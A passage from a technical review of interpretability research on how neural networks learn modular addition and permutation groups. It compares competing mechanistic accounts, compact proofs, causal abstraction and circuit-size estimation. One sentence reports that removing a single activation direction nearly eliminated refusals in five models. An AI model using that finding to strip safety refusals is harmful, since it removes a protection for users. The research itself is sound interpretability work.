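| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign for a only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

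The networks trained modulo 53 began with a higher loss because they had less training, but every intervention had the same kind of effect. Two of the effects can be explained by how Yip and colleagues had split the ReLU, into half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. If the half-input terms cancel when the network sums over its neurons, reversing both signs changes nothing, and switching to the absolute value doubles the logits. Doubling the logits roughly squares a small loss, and 0.071 squared is 0.005, close to the 0.0045 in the table. These two interventions therefore detect the cancellation, which many different algorithms could share.

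A defender of cosets could reply that addition modulo 53 has approximate cosets, in the sense of McCracken and colleagues. But then the interventions cannot distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that failing such a test can be strong evidence against an explanation, but passing it is only weak evidence in favor.

### Why the same evidence fits both accounts

The main evidence for group representations was that the logits correlate with the traces of ρ(abc⁻¹). Counting cosets produces the same correlation. For a candidate c, count how many of the 25 sets contain both c and the right answer ab. This is the number of objects that c and ab move to the same place, which is also the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves alone. The 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates in the same way as abc⁻¹ has a 1 on its diagonal for each of those objects, so its trace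 is the same number. This matrix splits into the trivial representation and the standard 4 × 4 matrices, and therefore

$$\text{number of shared sets}=1+\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$$

A network that simply counted shared cosets would have exactly the logits that Chughtai and colleagues predicted, apart from a constant.

Their ablations cannot distinguish the two explanations either. Whether ab belongs to X can be computed as a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab) plus a constant, so removing ρ(ab) from the hidden activity also removes the information about these cosets.

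Each account also left something unexplained. The matrix multiplication account does not explain why neurons are constant on cosets. It also does not explain why neurons for the same coset have similar outgoing weights (average correlation 0.81), while neurons for different but closely related subgroups have almost uncorrelated ones (−0.002), even though they often use the same group representation.

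The coset account does not explain why each neuron uses only one group representation. A function that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere always includes the trivial representation and at least one other, and for many subgroups it includes several. Stander and colleagues observed that the numbers a neuron assigns to cosets make all but one representation cancel, and acknowledged that they did not know why.

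### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that explains both observations. A group representation ρ can permute a finite set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set. For example, each matrix for three objects moves the corners of the triangle onto one another. For five objects, the standard 4 × 4 matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors u₁ to u₅ in four dimensions. If g moves the object at position j to position i, then ρ(g) turns u<sub>j</sub> into u<sub>i</sub>. The researchers found larger sets for other group representations, and for the even permutations of five objects they extracted the corners of an icosahedron from a network's weights.

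Each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors from the set, u<sub>i</sub> and u<sub>j</sub>, and all the neurons in a circuit share one further vector v. Up to scale, the neuron's output and its outgoing weight to answer c are

$$h_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ u_i\cdot\rho(a)v-v\cdot\rho(b)u_j\big),\qquad w_{c,ij}=-\,u_i\cdot\rho(c)u_j$$

Since ρ(b) maps u<sub>j</sub> to a vector in the set, the second term inside the ReLU can take only five values, the dot products of v with u₁ to u₅, which are the numbers t₁ to t₅ from the coset account. The same is true of the first term. With i = 5 and j = 1, the neuron is the one that tests for X. Its inputs are therefore constant on cosets. They are also weighted sums of the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b), so the neuron uses a single group representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The outgoing weight is lowest for answers that move the object at j to i, because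 the dot product of two vectors from the set is largest when they are the same vector.

Adding up all 25 neurons gives the logit

$$Q_c=K-\sum_{j=1}^{5}\max\big(0,\ t_{a^{-1}c(j)}-t_{b(j)}\big)$$

where K is the same for all inputs and answers. Here b(j) is the position to which b moves the object at j, and a⁻¹c(j) is the position it would have to be in for a to complete the move that c requires. For the right answer the two agree for every object, so the sum is zero. For a wrong answer they disagree somewhere. Since the five differences add up to zero, at least one of them must then be positive, which lowers the logit. One neuron for each pair is therefore enough, without the second neuron to catch negative inputs.

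This formula also helps explain the logits that traces could not. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the vectors scaled so that K is 8, the right answer scores 8. An answer that differs from it by swapping two objects scores 6, 4, 2 or 0, depending on which two, whereas the trace formula gives all such answers the same score. In this example traces explain only 53% of the variance of the logits, even though the network computes the formula exactly. Chughtai and colleagues had attributed similar shortfalls to a ReLU layer that multiplies matrices imprecisely. At least part of the shortfall could instead come from an exact calculation that isn't a trace.

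For the inputs to a single neuron, the new account is logically equivalent to the two old observations together. Wu and colleagues proved that any function that uses one group representation and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup must come from a ρ-set in this way. Their new findings are that the neurons in a circuit share the vector v, that they cover every pair of vectors with equal total weight, and that each neuron's outgoing weights follow from its incoming ones. They guessed the last of these from the networks of Yip and colleagues, where the output wave's phase is twice the input's.

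Theory now partly explains the structure of individual neurons. He and colleagues proved, for their simplified networks with squared inputs, that training reduces the matrix for each of a neuron's three sets of weights to rank one, so two vectors specify it. They also proved that the output matrix becomes a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed both properties in their ReLU networks. The full circuit also requires neurons to share a vector v and cover every pair, which the theorem does not show.

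A post on the forum LessWrong, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compares the two older accounts on a pair of groups with 104 members each, whose group representations have identical traces. Its author trained simple classifiers to identify the product's coset from a network's activity, and the classifiers were often perfect. But the four or five group representations that the network used contained enough information to identify the coset too, so the author concludes that cosets add nothing. If Wu and colleagues are right, this result is expected, because a neuron's coset values are themselves built from matrix entries. The result doesn't show that cosets play no part in the calculation. The test also covered only normal subgroups, for which the two ways of sorting into cosets coincide, while the neuron for X relies on subgroups for which they differ.

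### Compact proofs

Since interventions provided only weak support, Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with less computation, because the explanation makes many of the checks unnecessary. This is called a compact proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging accounts of how networks work, treats compact proofs as a measure of both accuracy and simplicity.

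The method comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 16.8 million sequences took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of their explanation took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed 70%. A proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out, including small errors in different parts of the network adding up to a large one, unless that can be ruled out.

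For S<sub>5</sub>, the proof by Wu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, using the vectors found in the trained network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the ideal network. In such a network the logit of c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, and one pair is enough to find it instead of 14,400.
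3. Calculate from the weights how far the trained network's logits could differ from the ideal ones, at worst, for each pair.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The trained network must answer all of them correctly.

A mistaken explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. If the ideal network is a poor match, the possible difference in step 3 is large and the guarantee shrinks, possibly to nothing.

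The researchers trained 100 networks on S<sub>5</sub> and also wrote a proof based on cosets.

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55% of networks that fit the account | 91.7% | not given separately |

Although the average guarantee was 50.4%, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and nothing for roughly half. The 55% of networks that fit the account had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for essentially the whole overall average (0.55 × 91.7% is 50.4%). The 91.7% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers looked for departures from their account among the networks with poor guarantees and then left those networks out.

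The work grows with the square of the group's size instead of its cube, so for 120 permutations the saving in time could have been much larger than threefold. The 0.75 seconds also exclude the time spent finding the vectors. The researchers repeated that search several times for each network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee.

The coset account could still be true despite its 0%. The account specifies that a neuron's inputs cancel when the product is in a certain set, but not how large they are otherwise, and it gives little detail about the outgoing weights, so the proof had to use worst-case assumptions about both. Wu and colleagues wrote this proof themselves, and they accept that some of its assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They read the result as a sign that the coset account is incomplete. In the published version, they describe their own account only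 as "a step towards unifying" the earlier ones.

Further evidence suggests that the account is correct for the networks that fit it. When the researchers replaced those networks' weights with the ideal ones, the loss fell every time, so whatever the account leaves out had been raising the loss slightly.

Networks departed from the account in two ways. In some, the neurons of a circuit had vectors that all lay in one plane, rather than sharing a single vector v. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights than the others, and the researchers suspect that training settled on an inferior solution. In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The researchers speculate that such a network approximates the full sum with a sample of its terms, much as the networks of Yip and colleagues approximate an integral, but they have not shown this.

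All 100 networks matched both of the older descriptions, with neurons that used one group representation and were nearly constant on cosets. Those descriptions had made one kind of network look like two algorithms. They had also missed differences between networks that became apparent only when the proofs failed. Such differences were at least as common in the other two groups the researchers tried. The account did not fit 48% of the 100 networks trained on the permutations of four objects, or 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

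## What it takes to show that two networks compute differently

For the permutation networks, researchers found two descriptions that each fitted most of the evidence. The dispute over clocks and pizzas also arises because the teams apply different standards for whether two algorithms are the same. The table lists four standards, roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Standard | What has to match | Verdict on clock and pizza |
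|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight, after reordering and rescaling neurons | Different, but so are two pizzas from different seeds |
| Features | The activity in corresponding layers, after a rotation | Different, because no rotation turns the pizza's disc of midpoints into the clock's circle |
| Causal structure | The effects of interventions on chosen intermediate variables | Same if the only variable is the position of a + b on the circle, different if the variables include products of coordinates |
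| Procedure | The overall strategy | Same, because both combine approximate cosets |

Comparing weights is too strict a test to be useful, since it counts almost every pair of trained networks as different. The conclusion about features applies to the textbook algorithms. The published networks, Model A and Model B, look more alike, since both form discs in the first layer, but they still don't match because their frequencies differ. A rotation can't make them match, because it preserves distances and so can't change which numbers are neighbours on a circle. Matching them would also require relabelling the numbers.

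Zhong and colleagues look at the variables inside the networks and find two algorithms, whereas McCracken and colleagues look at the procedure and find one. To settle this, someone has to choose a level of description first, because no standard is neutral between levels. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show that a definition of "same algorithm" that refers to no level leads to pathological results. Once the level is chosen, evidence can help show whether two networks compute differently, though each kind of evidence misses some things.

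### What behaviour cannot reveal

Two networks with quite different wiring can behave identically in an experiment. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example. (This is not the He team that studied group composition.) Each unit in the paper's networks is on or off and updates once per step, with some noise. In the recurrent network, each of four units receives input from the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. In the feed-forward chain, each unit copies the one before it. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

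Without noise, both networks return the input. The chain copies it twice. In the recurrent network, let x₁ to x₄ be the starting states of the four units, where 1 is on and 0 is off. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 are on if x₁ + x₃ + x₄, x₁ + x₂ + x₄ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃, respectively, are odd. After the next step, unit 1 is on if the total of these three sums is odd. The total is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄, which is odd exactly when x₁ is 1.

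The two networks are also equally noisy. A unit that is right with probability r has fidelity 2r − 1, and the overall fidelity is the product of the fidelities of the units involved. The recurrent units are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time, which gives 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155. The chain's copying units are each right 69.7% of the time, which gives 0.394² ≈ 0.155. In both networks, the output therefore equals the input in about 57.8% of trials.

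No number of such trials can reveal which network is running. Recording a single unit halfway through gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. The equivalence also holds only at this delay.

In modular addition, researchers get more information because they can see the logits as well as the answers. But logits can also be misleading, as they were in Yip and colleagues' constant-attention networks, which had clock-like logits.

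### The cost of establishing a claim

He and colleagues build a general theory on this idea. Take a claim about how a network works, and consider every mechanism that would make the claim false. An experiment can establish the claim only if its results would look different under all of those mechanisms. The information distance measures how different they would look in the hardest case:

$$D^*=\max_w\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_i w_i\,\operatorname{KL}\!\left(P^i_\theta\,\|\,P^i_{\theta'}\right)$$

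Here θ is the real mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. w<sub>i</sub> is the share of trials that use intervention i, and P<sup>i</sup> gives the probabilities of that intervention's outcomes. KL is the average evidence per trial in favour of θ over θ′. The value of the formula depends on the θ′ that is hardest to distinguish from θ when the trials are divided among the interventions in the best way.

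If D* is zero, more data cannot help. If D* is positive, any method that returns a false claim with probability at most α and is certain to return the true one eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. The team proved that an adaptive experiment approaches this minimum as α shrinks, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism in advance.

Suppose the claim is that an intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The hardest alternative is a rate of exactly 90%, so

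$$D^*=0.94\ln\frac{0.94}{0.90}+0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.10}\approx 0.0102$$

With α at 5%, the minimum is 293 trials. It rises to about 1,260 if the true rate is 92% and to about 5,230 if it is 91%, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. In one trained network, the team's practical method took a median of 1,280, 5,810 and 22,500 trials for these three gaps.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

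He and colleagues applied the theory to circuits using interchange interventions. They run a network on one input, replace the activity of some components with their activity on a second input, and check whether the output now follows the second input. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose replacement makes the output follow the second input more than 90% of the time.

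Thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, learned to read strings of six binary digits and report after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

This shows that accuracy does not determine how many units carry the information. It does not show that the networks follow different procedures, since both could compute the running parity, with one storing it in two units and the other spreading it over four. The threshold also means that a small difference can change the circuit size by a whole unit. As one network trained, its circuit size dropped from four to three when the best set of three units passed 90%, although the full network's accuracy was 100% before and after.

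The threshold also matters in language models. The team tested five models with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The components here are attention heads, and the table shows how often the best pair succeeded.

| Seed | Accuracy | Layers of the best pair | Success of the best pair | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
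|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99.2% | 8 and 10 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 49 | 98.9% | 8 and 10 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 |
| 81 | 99.7% | 8 and 10 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 |
| 343 | 99.5% | 8 and 10 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 |
| 777 | 99.8% | 8 and 9 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 |

The five models' circuits are all the same size at the 90% threshold but not at 95%. A head's position within its layer is as arbitrary as the order of neurons, so four of the five pairs of heads could be counterparts of one another. OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three heads at 90%, but its training differed from theirs in more than the seed.

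The team also examined seven larger models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, writing down each claim and its predicted cost before testing it. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and the cost fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads to do this, while a smaller and a larger one each needed exactly three.

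Proving exactly how many heads are needed can take many interventions. One successful set is enough to show that three heads suffice, but showing that two do not meant ruling out every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Sometimes the models turned out to be alike. In five models that usually refused harmful requests, removing a single direction from the activity reduced refusal rates from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

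### Many explanations of one network

Two explanations can differ even when they describe the same weights. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which is modular addition with p = 2. The network was small enough for them to list all 85 of its circuits, meaning the parts that still give every right answer when the rest is deleted. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in all.

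They also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and then searching for groups of neurons that behaved like those gates under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

The median number of circuit readings grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of readings, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

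Some of these explanations matter less than the totals suggest, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and because a circuit that works in isolation may not be the part the whole network relies on. But the two XOR algorithms do differ, so two teams that each stopped at the first explanation to pass the tests could report different algorithms for the same network.

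Méloux and colleagues consider whether this is a problem, since an explanation that lets us predict and control a network's behaviour may be good enough. That works for someone who wants to control a single network, but it is less satisfactory for comparing two, because the comparison needs explanations that differ only if the networks do. One remedy they discuss is to require an explanation to account for whatever it leaves out, which compact proofs also do by a different method.

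### The choice of variables

The search for gates relied on causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm passes if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and whether x₃ equals x₄, then outputs yes if the two checks give the same result.

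In their network, two hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both values are 0 only when x₁ = x₂, so together the neurons represent the check that x₁ equals x₂. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both of the algorithm's checks succeed and the answer is yes. If a researcher gives the two neurons the values they would have for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the check on x₁ and x₂ fails while the other still succeeds. The algorithm's answer and the network's answer both change to no.

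The same system can fit more than one causal diagram. Another algorithm also checks whether x₁ equals x₂, but then computes the final answer from all four inputs, without separately checking whether x₃ equals x₄. Comparing its two intermediate values gives the result of that missing check. Geiger and colleagues show that a one-to-one translation of the variables turns this algorithm's diagram into the original one. Whether two networks share a causal structure therefore depends on which variables a researcher treats as basic.

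If any map is allowed, the test can't distinguish between algorithms. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves the task. One important condition is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations and compute whatever the algorithm requires. In a pizza network, for example, the midpoint of two points on a circle determines both points unless it is the centre. A map could therefore compute the clock algorithm's products from that midpoint, even though the network itself never multiplies.

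This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia, a public family of language models, using the same name-completion task. The maps matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights, and also matched it to small trained models that cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The flexible maps failed on sentences with new names, so testing a map on unfamiliar inputs gives some protection against false matches.

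Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that connect causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable the network does not use. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The studies of modular addition are less at risk because researchers derived the variables from trigonometric formulas and looked for them along fixed directions, without training a flexible map to find them.

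### Features up to rotation

Comparing features directly avoids the need to propose an algorithm, but someone still has to decide which differences to ignore. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied the simplest case, a network with two layers and no ReLU. Its hidden activity is W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)$$

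so the hidden activity can change to MW₁x without affecting the output. A rotation leaves the distances between hidden vectors as they were, but a matrix that stretches some directions more than others does not. The researchers chose weights for which the hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant. They then did something similar with a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. They rearranged its activity on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping its classification of every training image the same.

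Most of this freedom disappears if the weights must also be as small as possible. In a linear network, the hidden activity is then unique up to rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues proved a similar result for networks that are as robust as possible to noise in their weights. Since weight decay penalises large weights, it is reasonable to expect some trained networks to have hidden activity that differs only by a rotation or reflection.

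In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) proposes that this is true of transformers in general. The evidence comes from a small transformer trained on nested brackets and from nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their seeds. McCann used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions and describe a network's activity as a combination of a few of them. An autoencoder from one Pythia model, applied to another's activity, usually did worse than guessing the average. After a single rotation fitted to line up the two models' activity, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

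This test is weaker than it looks, because in the small transformer the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activity. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the main directions of variation line up. Checking whether individual features become active on the same inputs is more informative. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between corresponding features was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so rotation removes some of the difference but a large part remains.

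At intermediate layers, at least 99% of one model's dictionary directions had a close counterpart in another's, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. This is puzzling because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave even the best matches below about 0.2. The close matches may therefore come from how the autoencoders were trained, for instance from shared starting values.

Two networks can also meet the feature standard and fail others. In the small transformer, McCann compared one seed with four others that shared its input and output weights. Behaviour matched within the chosen limit for three of the four. The weights did not match for any of them, even after a search over reorderings, rescalings and rotations. The effects of removing components in one network correlated with those in the others at 0.52 to 0.69, below McCann's target of 0.99.

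### Testing for a shared procedure

Sun and Toneva propose a test for whether two networks follow the same procedure that doesn't require first identifying the procedure. From each network they create variants that should follow the same procedure as the original, for example by altering components that play no part in the task. If the two networks share a procedure, a variant of one should resemble the other network as closely as it resembles its own original. The score is 1 if the two similarities cannot be told apart and 0 if they always can.

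They checked the method on a task where they knew the procedures. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same program scored high against each other. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs.

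A graded result like this would suit clock and pizza networks, whose logits lie on a scale. But the method requires researchers to know which components they can safely alter. For large networks, they learn this through circuit discovery, which has its own problems.

### Differences that come from the method

Circuit discovery usually starts from a set of example inputs and keeps the components that matter most for them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding, removing or replacing a few examples can change the circuit considerably, even if the new examples illustrate the same thing. It cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed a language model's circuit. Two identical networks could therefore appear to have different circuits if researchers examined them with different prompts.

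Their remedy is to run the discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that it selects nearly every time. If each run deletes an example with probability d, and a component has to appear in more than a share τ of the runs, the decision to keep it is guaranteed to survive any r changes to the set of examples, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln d}\right\rfloor$$

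With d = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The guarantee is statistical because the researchers estimate the shares from a finite number of runs. The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer components and were up to 56% more accurate. But a stable circuit is not necessarily the right one, since a method that always returned the same one of the 85 XOR circuits would be perfectly stable.

Small samples also cause false differences. Researchers often estimate the success of many candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report the smallest set that passes the threshold. This favours sets that did well by luck. He and colleagues tested this practice on the GPT-2 models. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the practice accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own method accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts.

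A comparison between seeds therefore needs a baseline for how much the result varies when researchers apply the same method twice to one network, using different examples. Modular addition avoids the sampling problem because researchers can run every pair of inputs. A direct test for the clock algorithm would hold a network's attention proportions at their average values and run all p² pairs. A clock network should then lose accuracy because it multiplies in its attention layer, while the accuracy of a network using the pizza algorithm should hardly change. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the test should mainly disrupt the two frequencies for which attention produced the products.

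## What decides which solution a network learns

Trained networks can differ in their phases, frequencies or group representations, and only some of these differences are due to chance. The network's design, the task, the starting weights and the training method all narrow the range of possible solutions, and researchers can now predict part of the outcome before training starts.

### Fixed and learned attention

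Zhong and colleagues found their pizza network with constant attention and their clock network with learned attention. To see what happens in between, they introduced an attention rate, α, which sets how much of the learned attention a network keeps:

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

M holds the learned mixing proportions and J is a table of ones. At α = 1 the attention is fully learned, and at α = 0 it is constant.

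The rate limits how much a network can multiply. Suppose the learned proportions for the two inputs are ½ + D and ½ − D. D depends on a and b, so it supplies the products that a clock needs. The formula turns the proportions into 1 − α/2 + αD and 1 − α/2 − αD. Since D is at most ½, the varying part, αD, can be as large as the constant part, 1 − α/2, when α is 1, a third as large when α is ½, and about 5% as large when α is 0.1.

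The researchers trained one-layer transformers with a width of 128 (the length of their internal vectors) at random attention rates. By their measures, the networks were pizzas at low rates and clocks at high rates, with a clear changeover in between. In a second experiment, they varied the width from 32 to 512 as well as the attention rate. The changeover came at higher rates in wider networks, and the boundary between pizzas and clocks was almost a straight line on a plot of width against attention rate.

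They explain this by the relative strength of attention and the network's other layers. Attention can multiply, which favours the clock algorithm, while the other layers favour the pizza algorithm. Widening the network makes those other layers more capable, but attention still weights each input by a single number, however long the vectors are.

They did not test this explanation separately, and one end of the result follows from the design, since constant attention makes symmetric gradients almost unavoidable. The effect of width is more informative. The boundary also depends on their two measures and the cut-offs they chose, 98% for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance. It covers only the minority of runs with circular embeddings, and the plot became noisier when they included the others. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that these measures detect whether a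 neuron's two phases are equal, the boundary shows where the phases begin to differ. Design would then still have a predictable effect, but a smaller one than a change of algorithm.

### Why the task favours waves

Attention and width do not explain why networks use waves at all. The four-neuron network described earlier solves modular addition by adding the inputs and subtracting p when the sum is p or more, but the networks researchers have analyzed do not work this way.

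Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a wave solution by hand, for a network whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron's input is cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), and its outgoing weight to answer c is cos(wc + φ₃). Squaring the input produces several terms, one of which is cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). Multiplied by the outgoing weight, this gives

$$\tfrac12\cos\big(w(a+b-c)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3\big)$$

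among other terms. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every neuron, these waves all peak at the right answer and add up, while the leftover terms have random phases and mostly cancel. Gromov then trained such networks with p = 97 by plain gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Even without weight decay, the trained weights were waves that approximately met the same condition, and their phases cancelled the leftover terms better than random ones do.

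This shows that training reaches the wave solution, but not why it reaches that one rather than another. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) propose a reason in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. A network's margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has over the highest-scoring wrong answer on any pair of inputs. Enlarging all the weights can raise the margin, so margins should be compared between networks whose weights have the same total size. When the penalty on large weights is very small, the networks that minimize the training objective have close to the largest possible margin for their size. The four-neuron network has a small margin for its size. The right answer leads by only 1, although some outgoing weights are as large as 2p(p − 1), which is 25,312 for p = 113.

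For networks that square their inputs, Morwani and colleagues proved that the largest margin requires every neuron to use a single frequency, with phases that meet Gromov's condition. Let U<sub>k</sub>, V<sub>k</sub> and W<sub>k</sub> be the strengths of frequency k in a neuron's weights for a, b and c. If the phases line up, the neuron's contribution to the right answer's average lead is proportional to

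$$\sum_k U_kV_kW_k,\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_k\left(U_k^2+V_k^2+W_k^2\right)\ \text{is fixed.}$$

A neuron that uses only one frequency, with strength s in each set of weights, contributes s³. Splitting it equally between two frequencies reduces each strength to s/√2 and the total contribution to 2(s/√2)³, or about 0.71s³. Splitting it among more frequencies reduces the total further.

The theorem also requires the network as a whole to contain every frequency. At any one frequency, the scores of all p candidates add up to zero, so the right answer's score determines the average score of the wrong ones. The margin depends on the highest wrong score, which is lowest when all the wrong answers tie. They tie only if every frequency is equally strong.

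Most trained networks do not fit this second prediction, since they use only a few frequencies. The penalty may be the reason. The proof uses an unusual penalty, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay sums the squares of the weights. In a network with a learned embedding, each circle passes through three sets of weights, so its output grows with the cube of its strength but its penalty only with the square. Dividing the same output among eight circles instead of one then doubles the penalty. A ReLU network without an embedding has only two sets of weights, so output and penalty both grow with the square, and extra circles do not increase the penalty. This argument is rough, but it fits the counts of McCracken and colleagues, who found that one-hot networks learn nearly all frequencies and networks with an embedding only a handful, but could not explain why.

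The prediction about single neurons has better support. In networks with p = 71 that squared their inputs and used the matching penalty, each neuron ended with nearly all its strength at one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, the main frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's squared strength. He et al., who described modular addition as a majority vote, showed that the same pressure exists from the start of training. While the weights are small, reducing the loss is approximately the same as raising the right answer's average lead over the other candidates. But margins cannot be the whole explanation, because the theory does not cover Gromov's runs, which minimized a different loss without any penalty.

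Morwani and colleagues extended the theorem to other groups, including S<sub>5</sub>. In a network with the largest margin on S<sub>5</sub>, each neuron uses one irreducible representation of the group, and the network as a whole uses all six nontrivial ones. The proof requires at least 1,190 neurons for S<sub>5</sub>, but the networks of Chughtai and colleagues had 128. A network that small may have to leave out some representations, and the theorem does not determine which.

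### Circuits that need fewer neurons

Chughtai and colleagues left open why those smaller networks learned the standard matrices of S<sub>5</sub> more often than the same matrices multiplied by the permutation's sign, which are equally large. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the signed version needing more neurons. In their account, a circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set that its matrices permute. The standard matrices permute a set of five vectors. Multiplying by the sign reverses a vector whenever the permutation is odd, so the set must also include each vector's opposite, for a total of ten.

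| Group representation of S<sub>5</sub> | Matrix size | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons for a full circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 × 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Five-dimensional, smaller set | 5 × 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard × sign | 4 × 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Five-dimensional, larger set | 5 × 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 × 6 | 20 | 400 |

(The sign needs only two neurons because there is a shortcut for single numbers. For the larger five-dimensional set, Wu and colleagues print 12 vectors in one table, but their fuller list of sets gives 10, which is the correct number.)

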